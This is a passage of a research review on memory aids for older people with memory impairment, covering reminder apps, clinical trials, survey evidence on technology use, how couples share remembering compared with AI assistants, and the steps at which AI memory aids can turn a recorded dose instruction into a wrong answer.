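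Overconfidence also distorts how a person weighs an assistant's answer. Once the woman with the tablets remembers doses no better than a coin toss, her assistant is 90% likely to be right whether or not her memory agrees with it. But if she still thinks she is right eight times in ten, she will put that chance at 69% when they disagree and 97% when they agree. She may reject a correct dose because of a false memory, and she will be too reassured when they agree, since her memory adds no information.

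People who cannot tell when they need help are probably better off with aids that don't depend on their noticing, such as an alarm set by a daughter or a rule of always reading the pharmacist's label. Habits formed early might help as well. In another experiment, Scarampi and Gilbert found that people who had been made to use reminders, or to do without them, tended to keep doing so once they were free to choose. Gilbert and colleagues point out that someone who refuses reminders to exercise her memory could keep refusing them as her memory declines, when this would do more harm. Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment did not follow people over years, so the idea that early habits survive the onset of dementia is a guess.

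### Can people learn to judge their own memory?

Poor judgement of one's memory may lead to poor use of aids, so Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, tested whether training that judgement helps. They had people predict their scores on nine practice trials and told them whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. People's predictions improved, but they used reminders no better than an untrained group.

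*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports another attempt, with a more sensitive version of the task and a £1 bonus for everyone who scored in the top half. The first experiment had 164 participants with a mean age of 35. Before each of five practice trials, the trained group predicted what percentage of the circles they would get right from memory. After each trial they saw their prediction, their actual score and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves. The other group practised without predictions or feedback. Just after the training, the trained group's predictions were off by 16 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 26. Reminder bias was also smaller in the trained group, at 0.81 points against 1.60, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

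The second experiment, with 416 people of about the same average age, separated the parts of the training.

| What participants did in practice | Average error in predicting their score (percentage points) | Average distance from the optimal indifference point (points) | Average reminder bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised only | 25.4 | 2.42 | +0.79 |
| Predicted their score | 28.2 | 2.29 | +0.71 |
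| Predicted, then saw their score | 17.5 | 1.86 | +0.38 |
| Predicted, saw their score and read whether they had over- or underestimated | 19.4 | 1.99 | +1.13 |

Reminder bias did not differ significantly between the groups and was largest in the group with the fullest training. Yet that group's choices were closer to the optimum than those of people who only practised. Both results are possible because some participants used too many reminders and others too few, so training can move both kinds of people towards the optimum without changing the average bias. Seeing the real score after making a prediction helped. Predicting alone did not reliably reduce either error, and telling people the direction of their mistake added nothing.

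Reminder use improved modestly, with a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the fully trained and untrained groups. An overall comparison of the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had also chosen average bias, rather than distance from the optimum, as their main outcome before collecting the data.

Participants in these experiments had to remember the lesson for one session at most. Even so, those in the second experiment remembered their original predictions as more accurate than they had been, and training did not prevent this. Someone with a failing memory would be even more likely to forget how inaccurate her predictions had been, so an assistant that kept a record of them might help her more than training. Having recently attempted a memory task may help too. Scarampi and Kliegel found that people of all ages rated their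 memory lower, and reported more memory failures, when they filled in the questionnaires after the task instead of before. People with Alzheimer's disease might need this kind of correction every day.

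## Do memory aids help an ageing or impaired memory over months and years?

The experiments described so far were mostly short, but someone with MCI may depend on an aid for years. It could help her to manage daily tasks, such as taking her tablets on time, and it could also strengthen or weaken her unaided memory. One effect can occur without the other, just as spectacles help people to read without improving their eyes. Clinical trials mostly measure how people manage with the aid, while evidence about unaided memory comes mainly from large surveys of older people.

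### Reminders on a phone

Trials of memory aids in people with impaired memory are recent. A 2017 Cochrane review, one of a series that collects and grades medical evidence, looked for studies of technology for memory support in dementia and found none it could include, according to Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*.

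*Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (Scullin and colleagues, 2021) reports a four-week randomised trial of 52 people with MCI or mild dementia, whose mean age was about 75. The researchers trained some participants to use a reminder app and others to dictate their plans into a voice recorder app. They then set tasks, such as phoning the laboratory on particular days, and asked participants how well they remembered things in daily life.

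Participants completed about 52% of the set tasks. Those with the reminder app did better in the first week, but those with the voice recorder were ahead by the fourth, which is a reason not to judge an aid by its first few days. Participants also reported much better everyday prospective memory than before the trial. Everyone had an aid, so the trial cannot show how much of that improvement came from the apps rather than from a month of training and attention. People who used their app more did better, even after the researchers adjusted for age and earlier test scores. The apps may have helped, or people who were coping well may have found it easier to keep using them.

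TechANS Lab's *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* describes plans for a larger, longer follow-up trial. It would compare a reminder app with a paper memory system in 200 people over four weeks, with checks after three and six months. Clinical Trials Finder, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists the trial as recruiting. The researchers expect the app to do better because its reminders sound automatically and a relative can send reminders to the phone.

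Two smaller studies also favour phones. According to *Metamemory*, a review of memory strategies, El Haj and colleagues gave 22 people with Alzheimer's disease either a smartphone calendar or a paper one, and the smartphone group missed fewer planned events. In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*, Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested ten people with MCI or mild dementia in a laboratory and found that they completed more tasks and checked less when they used the reminder app. Checking less saves effort when every reminder is right, as was presumably the case in the laboratory, but a person who has stopped checking is less likely to catch a wrong one.

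### An 18-month trial

The longest and largest of these trials had much less encouraging results. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,078 people with MCI in Spain and Sweden, each of whom took part with a relative or other informal carer. The researchers randomly assigned 537 of them to receive a tablet with an app called SMART4MD, which gave reminders about medicines and appointments and offered games and photographs. A nurse spent an hour and a half teaching each pair to use it. The other 541 had their usual care.

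| Outcome after 18 months | With the app | Usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life (13 to 52) | 36.3 | 35.6 | 0.75 (0.07 to 1.42) |
| Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of thinking and memory (0 to 30) | 25.4 | 25.3 | 0.17 (−0.27 to 0.61) |
| Independence in tasks such as shopping and handling money (0 to 8) | 5.8 | 5.9 | −0.05 (−0.30 to 0.21) |
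| Took both counted medicines as prescribed | 47% | 39% | 9 points (−2 to 20) |

The app group scored slightly higher on quality of life, the main outcome, but the result is not robust. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.2 the trial was designed to detect. It was not statistically significant at 12 months, and the analysis originally specified in the trial's protocol found no significant difference at 18 months either. Participants and nurses also knew who had the app, which could have influenced the ratings.

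The app mainly reminded people to take their medicines, and nurses checked whether they had by counting the pills left. The confidence interval runs from slightly worse than usual care to considerably better, so the trial leaves open whether the reminders worked. Nurses counted only the two medicines that each person took most often, and left out anyone whose dose had changed. They would therefore have left out the woman with the new tablets, although reminders seem most useful when a prescription is new or altered. Independence scores fell in both groups, from about 6.7 points to 5.8 or 5.9.

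About 40% of the pairs dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups. People who left the app group tended to be older and to have worse scores at the start, so the results describe those who were coping better. Of the 312 people with the app, 299 opened it at least once in the first six months, but only 195 did so in the next six. Half of the users opened it 125 times or fewer in the first year, or at most about once every three days. That is too seldom to manage daily medicines unless the alarms work without the app being opened. The researchers recorded only launches, so they do not know who saw or followed a reminder. In interviews, 16 participants said that they did not find the reminders useful.

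Scullin and colleagues' participants had four weeks of close contact with researchers, while the Spanish and Swedish participants had one lesson and then 18 months on their own. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, and suggests that people using an aid need continuing support from another person, though no trial here compared different amounts of support.

### Notebooks and cameras

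Clinicians also teach people with MCI to keep a memory notebook for appointments, tasks and each day's events. Thomas, McClymont and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Memory Support System (eMSS)*, set out to turn one such paper system into a calendar for phones and tablets. Their project was to develop and test a prototype, a stage before any trial of whether it helps people manage better over months.

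SenseCam, a camera developed by Microsoft researchers, was instead meant to help people remember events. It hung round the wearer's neck and automatically took hundreds of pictures a day, which the wearer could later watch in quick succession on a computer. In the best-known study, published in 2007, Berry and colleagues worked with a woman whose memory had been severely damaged by inflammation of the brain. After reviewing the pictures, she recalled about 80% of recent events, and she still remembered them after three months without looking at the pictures. With a written diary, she recalled about half, and a month after she stopped reading it she recalled nothing.

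This differs from the laboratory finding that people remember less of what they store outside their heads, probably because she kept returning to her record, whereas people in the list experiments lost theirs. Going over a record repeatedly may work as rehearsal. However, this was one patient, and her illness differed from Alzheimer's disease, which gets steadily worse.

HippoCamera, a more recent system similar to SenseCam, runs on a phone and replays cues from a person's own life. Barense and Hong (2025) describe it in *An easy‐to‐use smartphone intervention that improves memory for real‐world recent events*. They have used it in a residential home for older people and in a fully remote programme, and they present it as improving both memory and mood. Their paper is a summary of a conference talk and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

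### Aids that talk

Yiannis and colleagues tested a voice assistant with 30 Australians aged 60 to 85 who reported a recent diagnosis of MCI or dementia. For 12 weeks, half had an Amazon Alexa device with a screen, which delivered a programme of prompts. A psychologist first helped each person choose two or three goals, such as keeping appointments, taking medicines or writing a life story. The other half had usual care and a weekly email of advice.

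All but one of the 30 participants finished the trial, and nine of the 15 people with the device met or exceeded their goals. The comparison group did not set goals, so choosing a goal and discussing it with a psychologist may explain some of this success. Carers saw no difference between the groups in how well people managed daily activities. People with the device reported using more memory strategies, such as lists and alarms, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had tested many outcomes without correcting for it. Reminders about activities and appointments were the most popular choice, but also the only part of the programme in which participants responded to prompts less often than the researchers had hoped. A recipe helper was dropped after two weeks because people could not navigate it by voice.

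That programme used prepared messages. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, tested a system that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to compose its side of a conversation. The model comes from the South Korean company Naver, where some of the researchers work. The system called 80 people with dementia in Seoul twice a week for 31 weeks to chat and ask about their health.

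This is one of the few studies of a conversational aid that tested people's memory when they were not using it. The median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10, and the median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6 out of 15. Scores for attention and language did not change. Among the 17 men, memory did not improve and attention got worse. The study had no comparison group, as the researchers acknowledge, so it does not establish the "beneficial effect" in its title. Scores could also have improved because people had taken the test before, because some had an unusually bad day at the first test, or because medicines or help from family changed during the seven months.

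*Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing* (Meng, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that lasted one session. Twenty people in China aged 67 to 80, all diagnosed with cognitive impairment, spent ten minutes telling a story from their lives. Ten had help from a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It asked people with milder impairment open questions and the others yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It also drew on a list of life events that relatives or carers had confirmed. The other ten had a session of the same length with prompts that were not personalised.

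Psychiatrists who did not know who had used the chatbot rated the stories from 1 to 5, judging only the participants' own words. The average rating rose from 2.77 to 2.95 with the chatbot and slipped from 2.85 to 2.80 without it. The chatbot users' moods also improved more. Meng and colleagues present this as a test of whether the idea is workable and list what it cannot establish:

- whether any benefit lasts beyond the session
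- which part of the system helped
- whether chance differences between two groups of ten explain the result, since they did not assign people at random
- whether people really found the chatbot as easy to use as they said, since novelty raises ratings and people with cognitive impairment tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says
- whether the results hold for newer models or for people outside the four provinces where they recruited
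- whether the system is safe in everyday use

They also did not check how closely the staff-run comparison sessions matched the chatbot's. The psychiatrists scored how coherent, detailed and distinctive the stories were, but not whether they were true, so a vivid mistake could have raised a score. Two participants noticed that the chatbot's rewriting did not sound like them and wanted to be able to check or change it.

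### Technology use and memory in large surveys

Benge and Scullin published the largest review of technology use and cognitive ageing in 2025. According to *Pandora's box* (2025), a digest of research in a psychiatry journal, they found 136 papers on adults over 50 and pooled 57 of them, covering 411,430 people. Those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment and slower cognitive decline, even after adjusting for wealth, health, education and similar factors.

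Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, give Benge and Scullin's main odds ratio as 0.42. This means that the odds of impairment (the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not) were 0.42 times as high among technology users as among non-users. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, between nine and ten in every 100 users would be.

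Wu and colleagues' analysis, published in November 2026, covered only internet use and only scores on cognitive tests. They pooled 25 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.49 for good cognition. Benge and Scullin's figure of 0.42 was for impairment, so the comparable figure is 1 ÷ 0.42, or 2.38. Both estimates link technology use to better cognition, but the newer one is much smaller. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the broader range of devices in the earlier review. People who use several devices may also be healthier and better off to begin with.

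Even an odds ratio of 1.49 is probably too high. Small studies with unimpressive results often go unpublished, and the published ones had the lopsided pattern that this produces. When Wu and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 13 studies that might be missing, the odds ratio fell to 1.11. They say the original may be "slightly overestimated", but the correction removes about three quarters of the effect on the logarithmic scale used to pool odds ratios. The lopsided pattern could also have come from real differences among the studies, which were very large, so 1.11 is itself uncertain. Studies that reported odds ratios directly gave 1.88, while those whose results Wu and colleagues had to convert gave 1.25. The paper also gives 2.87 as the pooled figure after removing a weak study, yet describes the estimate as materially unchanged. These discrepancies make the size of the association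 less certain than its direction.

### Does technology protect memory, or does memory loss end technology use?

Someone who can no longer remember her password may give up online banking. A survey would then record her as a non-user with a poor memory, even though the memory loss came first. This is reverse causation, and a made-up example shows how strong an association it can create.

Suppose that 1,000 people all use the internet at 65, and that it does nothing for their memory. Later, 200 of them develop memory impairment, and half of those give up the internet. Of the other 800, 30% also give it up, perhaps because of poor eyesight or cost. There are now 660 users, of whom 100 are impaired, and 340 non-users, of whom 100 are impaired. The odds ratio for impairment is

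(100 ÷ 560) ÷ (100 ÷ 240), or about 0.43,

almost exactly what Benge and Scullin found, without any protection at all. This does not show that their result arose in this way, since some of their studies followed people over time. But 20 of the 31 studies in Wu and colleagues' review tested people only once, and such studies cannot show which came first.

Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor produces both computer use and better memory. People with more schooling and money tend to do better on memory tests and are also more likely to own a computer. Researchers adjust for this, but their measures are crude. Years of education, for example, are a poor guide to how curious someone is or how readily they learn new things.

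Wu and colleagues describe a study that followed older people over time and found that users of information technology were 27% less likely than non-users to develop cognitive impairment. Looking at what happens when people start or stop using the technology is more informative. Hsu, Spaulding and Jutkowitz (2025) did this in *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, with 5,566 Americans aged 65 and over who had no dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 2015. Interviewers asked them each year until 2022 about five online activities and tested their recall of ten words, immediately and after a delay.

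People who began ordering prescriptions online scored 0.073 standard deviations higher on the memory test, and those who stopped banking online scored 0.078 lower. The standard deviation was about three words, so each difference is roughly a fifth of a word on a 20-point test. People who started shopping online or using social media also had slightly better memory. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, Hsu and colleagues ran lagged models, which compare activity in one year with memory in another. Only the memory associations with starting online prescriptions and stopping online banking remained.

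A one-year lag cannot settle whether giving up online banking worsens memory or failing memory makes people give it up. Alzheimer's disease damages the brain for many years before a diagnosis, and handling money online is a complicated task that people may give up early. A woman could stop banking online in 2018 because her memory had been slipping since 2016, and score worse in 2019 for the same reason. The prescription result is no easier to interpret, because people whose memories are holding up may be the ones who take on a new website. Hsu and colleagues recommend encouraging older people to order prescriptions online and keep up online banking, but they also call for trials, which is the sounder conclusion.

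### Reserve and disuse

Two hypotheses predict different effects from memory aids. Researchers think that schooling and demanding activities build cognitive reserve, the ability to keep functioning well despite brain damage. The technological reserve hypothesis holds that learning and using digital devices also builds this reserve. The disuse hypothesis holds that abilities fade when people stop exercising them, so a device would be harmful if people used it instead of their own memory. Both predictions depend on whether a device adds mental work or takes it away.

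Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between social use (odds ratio 1.55), entertainment (1.46) and practical tasks such as banking and searching (1.38) in their association with better cognition. This gives little support to the hypothesis that demanding use builds reserve, which might lead us to expect a stronger association for online banking than for watching films. However, the categories overlap, and the study could have missed a real difference.

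The surveys also give no sign that technology causes a large loss of memory over the years, since users do better than non-users. Confounding and reverse causation both make users look better, so they could still hide a small loss. The poorer recall that offloading causes in the laboratory does not show a lasting loss either, because people recalled more again as soon as they were warned that the next list would not be available.

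The SMART4MD trial avoids both problems because it assigned the tablets at random. After 18 months, scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination were almost the same in the two groups, and the confidence interval makes an average loss of more than about a third of a point out of 30 unlikely. This is some reassurance that a reminder app does not speed up decline in people with MCI, but it is no evidence that the app slows decline. The trial was a weak test of either effect because people used the app so little, many dropped out, and the examination has only a few questions about memory.

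The large reviews and cohorts provide little evidence about AI assistants because they cover computers, phones, email and the internet in general, mostly from before chatbots were in common use. Hsu and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. To order a prescription online, a person has to find the site, remember a password and check the dose and quantity. An assistant that places the order removes much of that work. If the benefit to memory comes from that effort, the person may benefit less from the assistant than from the website. If people with better memories use more technology, surveys will show that chatbot users have better memories too, whether or not chatbots help.

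## Can an AI system share remembering the way a spouse does?

An assistant that answers questions, gives reminders and keeps notes does some of what a spouse does for many older people. The woman with the tablets could ask her husband what the nurse said instead of asking her phone. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how couples remember together, often using Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory. Researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to AI.

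### How couples divide remembering

In Wegner's theory, couples share all three stages of remembering. When they take in information, each partner attends to the details of some subjects and leaves the rest to the other, so the details are stored in two separate memories. To retrieve something, they have to know which of them to ask. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of someone who does not know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking their partner.

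This works only if each partner knows roughly what the other knows in detail. In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (1995), Wegner compares the arrangement to a computer network in which each machine needs an up-to-date directory of what the others hold. Strangers start with a poor directory based on stereotypes about age and sex. Partners improve theirs by agreeing who will deal with the bills, learning each other's interests, and noticing who had the better chance to find something out, such as who took the phone call about a party.

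A couple's shared memory can also fail in a way that one person's memory cannot. If one partner has always remembered directions and the other starts to take over without a clear agreement, each may leave the route to the other, so that neither knows it.

### Telling couples who should remember what

Wegner and his co-authors tested the theory with 59 dating couples at a Texas university who had been together for at least three months. They kept some couples together and split others up, pairing each person with a stranger of the opposite sex. Without talking, the pairs studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. In some pairs, the researchers named one person the "expert" in certain subjects and the other the expert in the rest. The pairs expected to be tested together, but the researchers tested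 each person separately and counted the items that at least one member of each pair remembered.

Couples remembered more items than strangers without assigned subjects (31.4 versus 27.6) but fewer with them (23.8 versus 30.1). The paper also gives a slightly different pair of averages for the strangers, with the same pattern. Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour and that the imposed one interfered with it.

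The harm from the imposed division is the stronger result. Without the division, the couples' advantage was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in just the predicted direction, and the researchers call it not particularly robust. Couples also duplicated each other's memories no less than strangers did, though we might expect less overlap if they were splitting the list between them. Each person remembered more when sitting with their own partner. The evidence that couples shared a directory is better. On average, they agreed on which of them knew more about 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. However, the researchers did not check whether the partners were right.

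### When two older people remember more together

Two people nearly always remember more than one person does, so psychologists compare what a pair recalls together with the pooled score of the same two people recalling alone. If a wife recalls bread and milk and her husband recalls milk and eggs, their pooled score is three, because milk counts once. Strangers who recall a list together usually fall short of their pooled score, partly because each person's way of searching their memory disrupts the other's. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

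For *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (2018), Barnier, Harris and colleagues visited 39 healthy Australian couples aged 68 to 90, married for 49 years on average. They tested the partners separately and, a week later, together.

| What couples had to recall | Pooled score from recalling alone | Score recalling together |
|---|---|---|
| 24 words, first attempt | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| 24 words, fourth attempt | 20.5 | 20.4 |
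| Countries in Europe | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Friends they had in common | 30.9 | 47.6 |

Couples did worse together on their first attempt at the word list, but together they recalled far more friends than their separate lists contained. About two years later, the researchers tested 32 of the couples together again and found much the same pattern. Couples who had benefited most the first time tended to do so again on three of the four tests.

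All the couples had first done the tasks alone, so practice may have helped them a week later, though it is less likely to explain the result after two years. The friends test is also a weak measure of accuracy, because the researchers counted any friend with a first name and a surname and could not tell whether the couple really knew that person.

Some couples gained more than others. The closeness they reported did not predict which ones, but on the friends task and the first attempt at the word list, couples did better when they discussed a strategy, such as listing one partner's colleagues and then the other's. Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2019), in *Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples*, analysed recordings of 39 couples listing countries and friends. Couples recalled more when they gave each other cues, responded to them,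 repeated what the other had said, encouraged each other and kept trying. In couples who corrected each other more, one partner tended to do most of the talking, but these couples did not recall less. These are correlations, so good recall may also have made the conversation go better.

Older couples can also help each other recall particular events. In *Reaping what they sow*, Barnier, Priddis and colleagues found that 20 long-married couples gave more relevant detail about events when they remembered together than alone.

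### When one partner's memory is impaired

A healthy spouse can make up for a good deal of memory loss. Barnier and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which people with Alzheimer's disease recalled more details of their own lives when their spouses prompted them. In another study, *With a little help from my spouse*, older people with poorer thinking skills did as well at a guessing task as those with better skills when they worked with their spouse, but not when they worked with a stranger.

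Baird, Harris and colleagues compared solo and joint recall in nine couples in which one partner had a brain injury or epilepsy. Couples typically recalled more together, but the patient usually contributed less than when working alone. Some healthy partners took over the remembering, which the researchers call survival scaffolding. Others gave cues and structure to help the patient remember, which they call stability scaffolding. Nine couples are too few to show which style is better, and none of the patients was described as having dementia.

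Conversations at home may not be about accuracy at all. In *Keeping the conversation going*, Slocombe, Peel and colleagues (2022) studied 26 hours of video from three British households in which one person had dementia. The healthy partners often supplied the memory themselves and added a short question that needed only a "yes". Talking about a flower show, Graham, 87, said to his wife June, who has Alzheimer's disease, "We've been once haven't we". June agreed, and Graham then said he could not remember whether they had booked tickets.

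By agreeing, June stayed in the conversation and avoided admitting that she had forgotten, if she had. But her agreement gave Graham no independent evidence that they had been to the show. Slocombe and colleagues acknowledge that such questions leave people with dementia less room to disagree, although they saw no sign that anyone resented them. *Shared remembering as support against cognitive decline in aging and dementia* (2026), a review, concludes that a carer who remembers on someone's behalf can help sustain that person's identity and relationships. But an AI system that imitated such a carer when asked about a medicine would be dangerous, because "You took one this morning, didn't you?" invites a "yes" from someone who has no idea.

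### Comparing a spouse with an AI system

Someone who was at an event can serve as an independent witness to it. If the husband of the woman with the tablets was also at the clinic and remembers the same dose, she has good reason to believe it, since they are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately. If she went alone and dictated the dose to her phone that evening, the note protects her from forgetting it later. But even if the assistant repeats her words perfectly, it will be right only as often as she was. If she misheard the nurse, the note will match her memory, but the dose will be wrong.

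An assistant that recorded the appointment is in a better position, and may do better than a husband who was thinking about the car park. But a sound recording leaves out what the nurse pointed to on the packet. The assistant also lacks the decades of shared life that probably explain why couples did so well at naming their friends.

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI in their jobs. The interviewees said that it only reacted to what they gave it and rarely responded with a question or a different opinion. Like a spouse who takes over, a chatbot that works this way will answer the woman's question about the dose without first helping her recall what the nurse said. If she hears "two" before she has tried to remember, she can no longer tell whether she would have said "two" herself. Chatbots can be designed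 to ask questions, as the memoir chatbot that Meng and colleagues tested in China did when it asked people open questions about their lives.

Spouses can catch mistakes without being asked. A husband may notice that his wife is opening the pill box for the second time, or interrupt when she gives a friend the wrong date. Harris and colleagues' finding suggests that couples can correct each other without recalling less. An assistant can correct a mistake only if it has some record of what she did or said, and it cannot protect her from her errors if it gives way as soon as she objects, as the chatbot in the Strathclyde focus groups did. But spouses also let mistakes pass, sometimes out of kindness, and their own memories are ageing.

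The fourth difference is in the user's own directory. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, a theoretical paper on work groups, defines the accuracy of such a system as how correct its members are about each other's expertise. Calibrated reliance can similarly be described as having an accurate idea of what a partner knows and how dependably. After 49 years, a wife has probably learned that her husband remembers prices but mixes up dates. She may not know whether her AI assistant recorded Monday's appointment, is relying on what she told it, or is giving the usual dose of a medicine rather than hers. She also has to learn this with a failing memory, and a software update can make what she has learned outdated.

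Meske and colleagues' interviewees had worked out a rough directory of this kind. They trusted AI to improve text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply scientific facts or quotations. Transactive memory theory would predict that people drop an unreliable partner, but the interviewees kept using AI and checked its answers. Meske and colleagues suggest adding "trust markers" to the theory, meaning that people remember when a source needs checking as well as what information it has. The interviewees could check the answers because they had enough knowledge and memory. Someone who can only partly verify them may remember that an answer needs checking but be unable to check it.

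### Is an AI system a transactive partner?

Wegner developed his theory for couples, families and friends, but much of the later research has been about organisations, as Barnier, Klein and Harris point out in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*. Researchers who apply the theory to AI mostly use the workplace version and look for specialisation (each member knows what the others are good at), credibility (members trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (they divide the work smoothly).

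The argument for counting AI systems as partners is that people treat them as partners when deciding what to remember and whom to ask. Meske and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hopf and colleagues arguing that an AI system can meet the requirements for membership. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes Akgun and Toker's questionnaire for measuring transactive memory between people and generative AI, which includes how well users think the AI can reason and remember. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) applies transactive memory theory to students and treats credibility as what determines when they rely on AI and when they check it. Wegner's own account leaves some room for AI partners, since he and his co-authors describe partners as each other's external memory aids.

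The argument against is that the directory is one-sided. Husband and wife each know something about what the other remembers, whereas Meske and colleagues' interviewees felt that the AI had little idea of what they knew. One said of what it did learn, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again." That depends on the product. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025), a survey of the technology, describes systems that keep records outside the model and use them to recall earlier interactions. But a log of past conversations is not a directory of the user's memory. To share remembering as a spouse does, the assistant would need to estimate what this woman tends to forget and revise that estimate as her illness progressed. A questionnaire about users' perceptions cannot show whether a system does this.

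On present evidence, the case against comparing an AI system to a spouse is stronger for people whose memory is failing. None of these AI papers reports testing such people, and the interviews were with people at work. The word "partner" could also mislead users into expecting an assistant to step in as a spouse would. It is safer to treat the assistant as an external store that can talk, and to find out what it records and when it will offer information without being asked.

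A couple already shares the work of remembering, and an AI assistant can change how they divide it. If their daughter sets it up to handle all medical matters, the husband may stop listening to the nurse while his wife still expects him to remember. Wegner and colleagues found that young couples together recalled about a quarter less when a division of labour was imposed on them, but they tested the couples only once, and couples might adapt with practice. Until they do, the wife has a second record of the appointment if her husband keeps listening.

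## How do AI memory aids come to give wrong answers?

An assistant that recorded the appointment can give a more accurate account of it than a distracted husband. But when the woman with the tablets asks about her dose, software puts together an answer from the recording in several steps instead of playing back the nurse's words, and a mistake at any step can change the dose in the answer.

Suppose the nurse said on Monday, "One tablet a day until Thursday, then two." On Wednesday, the right answer is one. Each row of this table gives a mistake that would lead the assistant to answer "two".

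| Step | What the system does | How it could arrive at "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Records the sound | The phone is in her handbag and picks up only "then two" |
| Transcription | Turns the sound into text | It writes "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" |
| Attribution | Labels who said what | Her husband asks, "So, two a day?", and the system labels his words as the nurse's |
| Extraction | Picks out what seems worth keeping and summarises it | The summary reads "New medicine, two tablets a day" |
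| Storage | Adds the summary to earlier records or updates them | She took two a day of her old medicine, and the system discards the new instruction as a repeat |
| Retrieval | Looks for records that match the question | It returns a note about her painkillers |
| Answer | Words a reply from the records it found | The record is right, but the system shortens it to "two" |

Small error rates add up over seven steps. If each step were right 97% of the time, and none corrected an earlier mistake, the answer would be right about 81% of the time (0.97⁷).

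### From sound to text

*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all of these steps. REMORA is a memory assistant for phones and web browsers, developed at Salim Habib University in Karachi for people with memory problems. It records conversations with the speakers' consent and answers questions about them.

The researchers tested the software's transcription on recordings of people reading English aloud, and added noise or echo to some of the recordings. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken.

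| Recording | Word error rate | Words replaced | Words dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% |
| Light noise | 7.24% | 6.77% | 0.20% |
| Moderate noise | 9.29% | 8.67% | 0.20% |
| Heavy noise | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% |
| Mild echo, as in an ordinary room | 10.03% | 9.31% | 0.33% |

In the heavy noise, the speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise. The error rate nearly doubled, but the software still dropped fewer than three words in a thousand. Nearly all its mistakes were wrong words, which are harder to notice than missing ones. Someone reading "One tablet a day until …, then two" would see that a word was missing, but if the software had wrongly filled the gap with "Tuesday", the sentence would read normally.

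If errors struck each word independently, a transcript of the nurse's eight-word instruction would contain at least one error about 37% of the time at the lowest error rate and 59% of the time at the rate for heavy noise. Real errors tend to cluster, and most would not change the dose, so the danger to any one instruction is smaller. The percentages are uncertain because Jawaid and colleagues transcribed only 8,171 of the 19,175 planned clips, and took them in consecutive blocks instead of at random.

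Speech in a clinic is probably harder for software to transcribe than reading aloud. For *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), researchers used software to transcribe 1,108 recorded primary care visits and compared some of the results with 92 human transcripts. The word error rate was 45.2%. The researchers think this figure overstates the errors, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about background sounds, but they also blame poor audio.

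The position of the microphone also affects the accuracy of the transcript. In *MUSCAT* (2026), a test of speech recognition on recorded conversations, the microphone in smart glasses gave the best transcripts of the wearer, an improvement of up to 29% over another device. Results for the other speaker were mixed. That is a problem for a memory aid, because the patient wears the device and the nurse gives the instructions.

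Software also has to work out who is speaking. *VoxCare* (2026), a study of hospital staff who wore microphones, separates three kinds of mistake: missing speech, taking background noise for speech, and confusing one speaker with another. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 adults wore a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days. The software learned each wearer's voice from a 20-second sample and labelled everything "User" or "Other". Participants later read their transcripts and corrected any wrong labels.

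Labels like these would not distinguish the nurse from the husband, because both are "Other". Correcting the labels also depends on remembering the conversation, which someone with MCI may be unable to do. To protect the participants' privacy, the researchers deleted the audio as soon as the software had processed it, so the participants could not have checked it either.

### From text to a stored record

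REMORA uses a language model to pick out the parts of a transcript that someone may need later, such as tasks, appointments, instructions, names and where people put things. It discards greetings and small talk. For each item, it stores a short summary, the speaker, the time and the original transcript text.

Summarising can introduce new mistakes. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, sort them into three kinds:

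- Omission leaves out something important. The record of the nurse's instruction might lose "until Thursday".
- Corruption changes a fact. The record might swap the doses, with two tablets until Thursday and then one.
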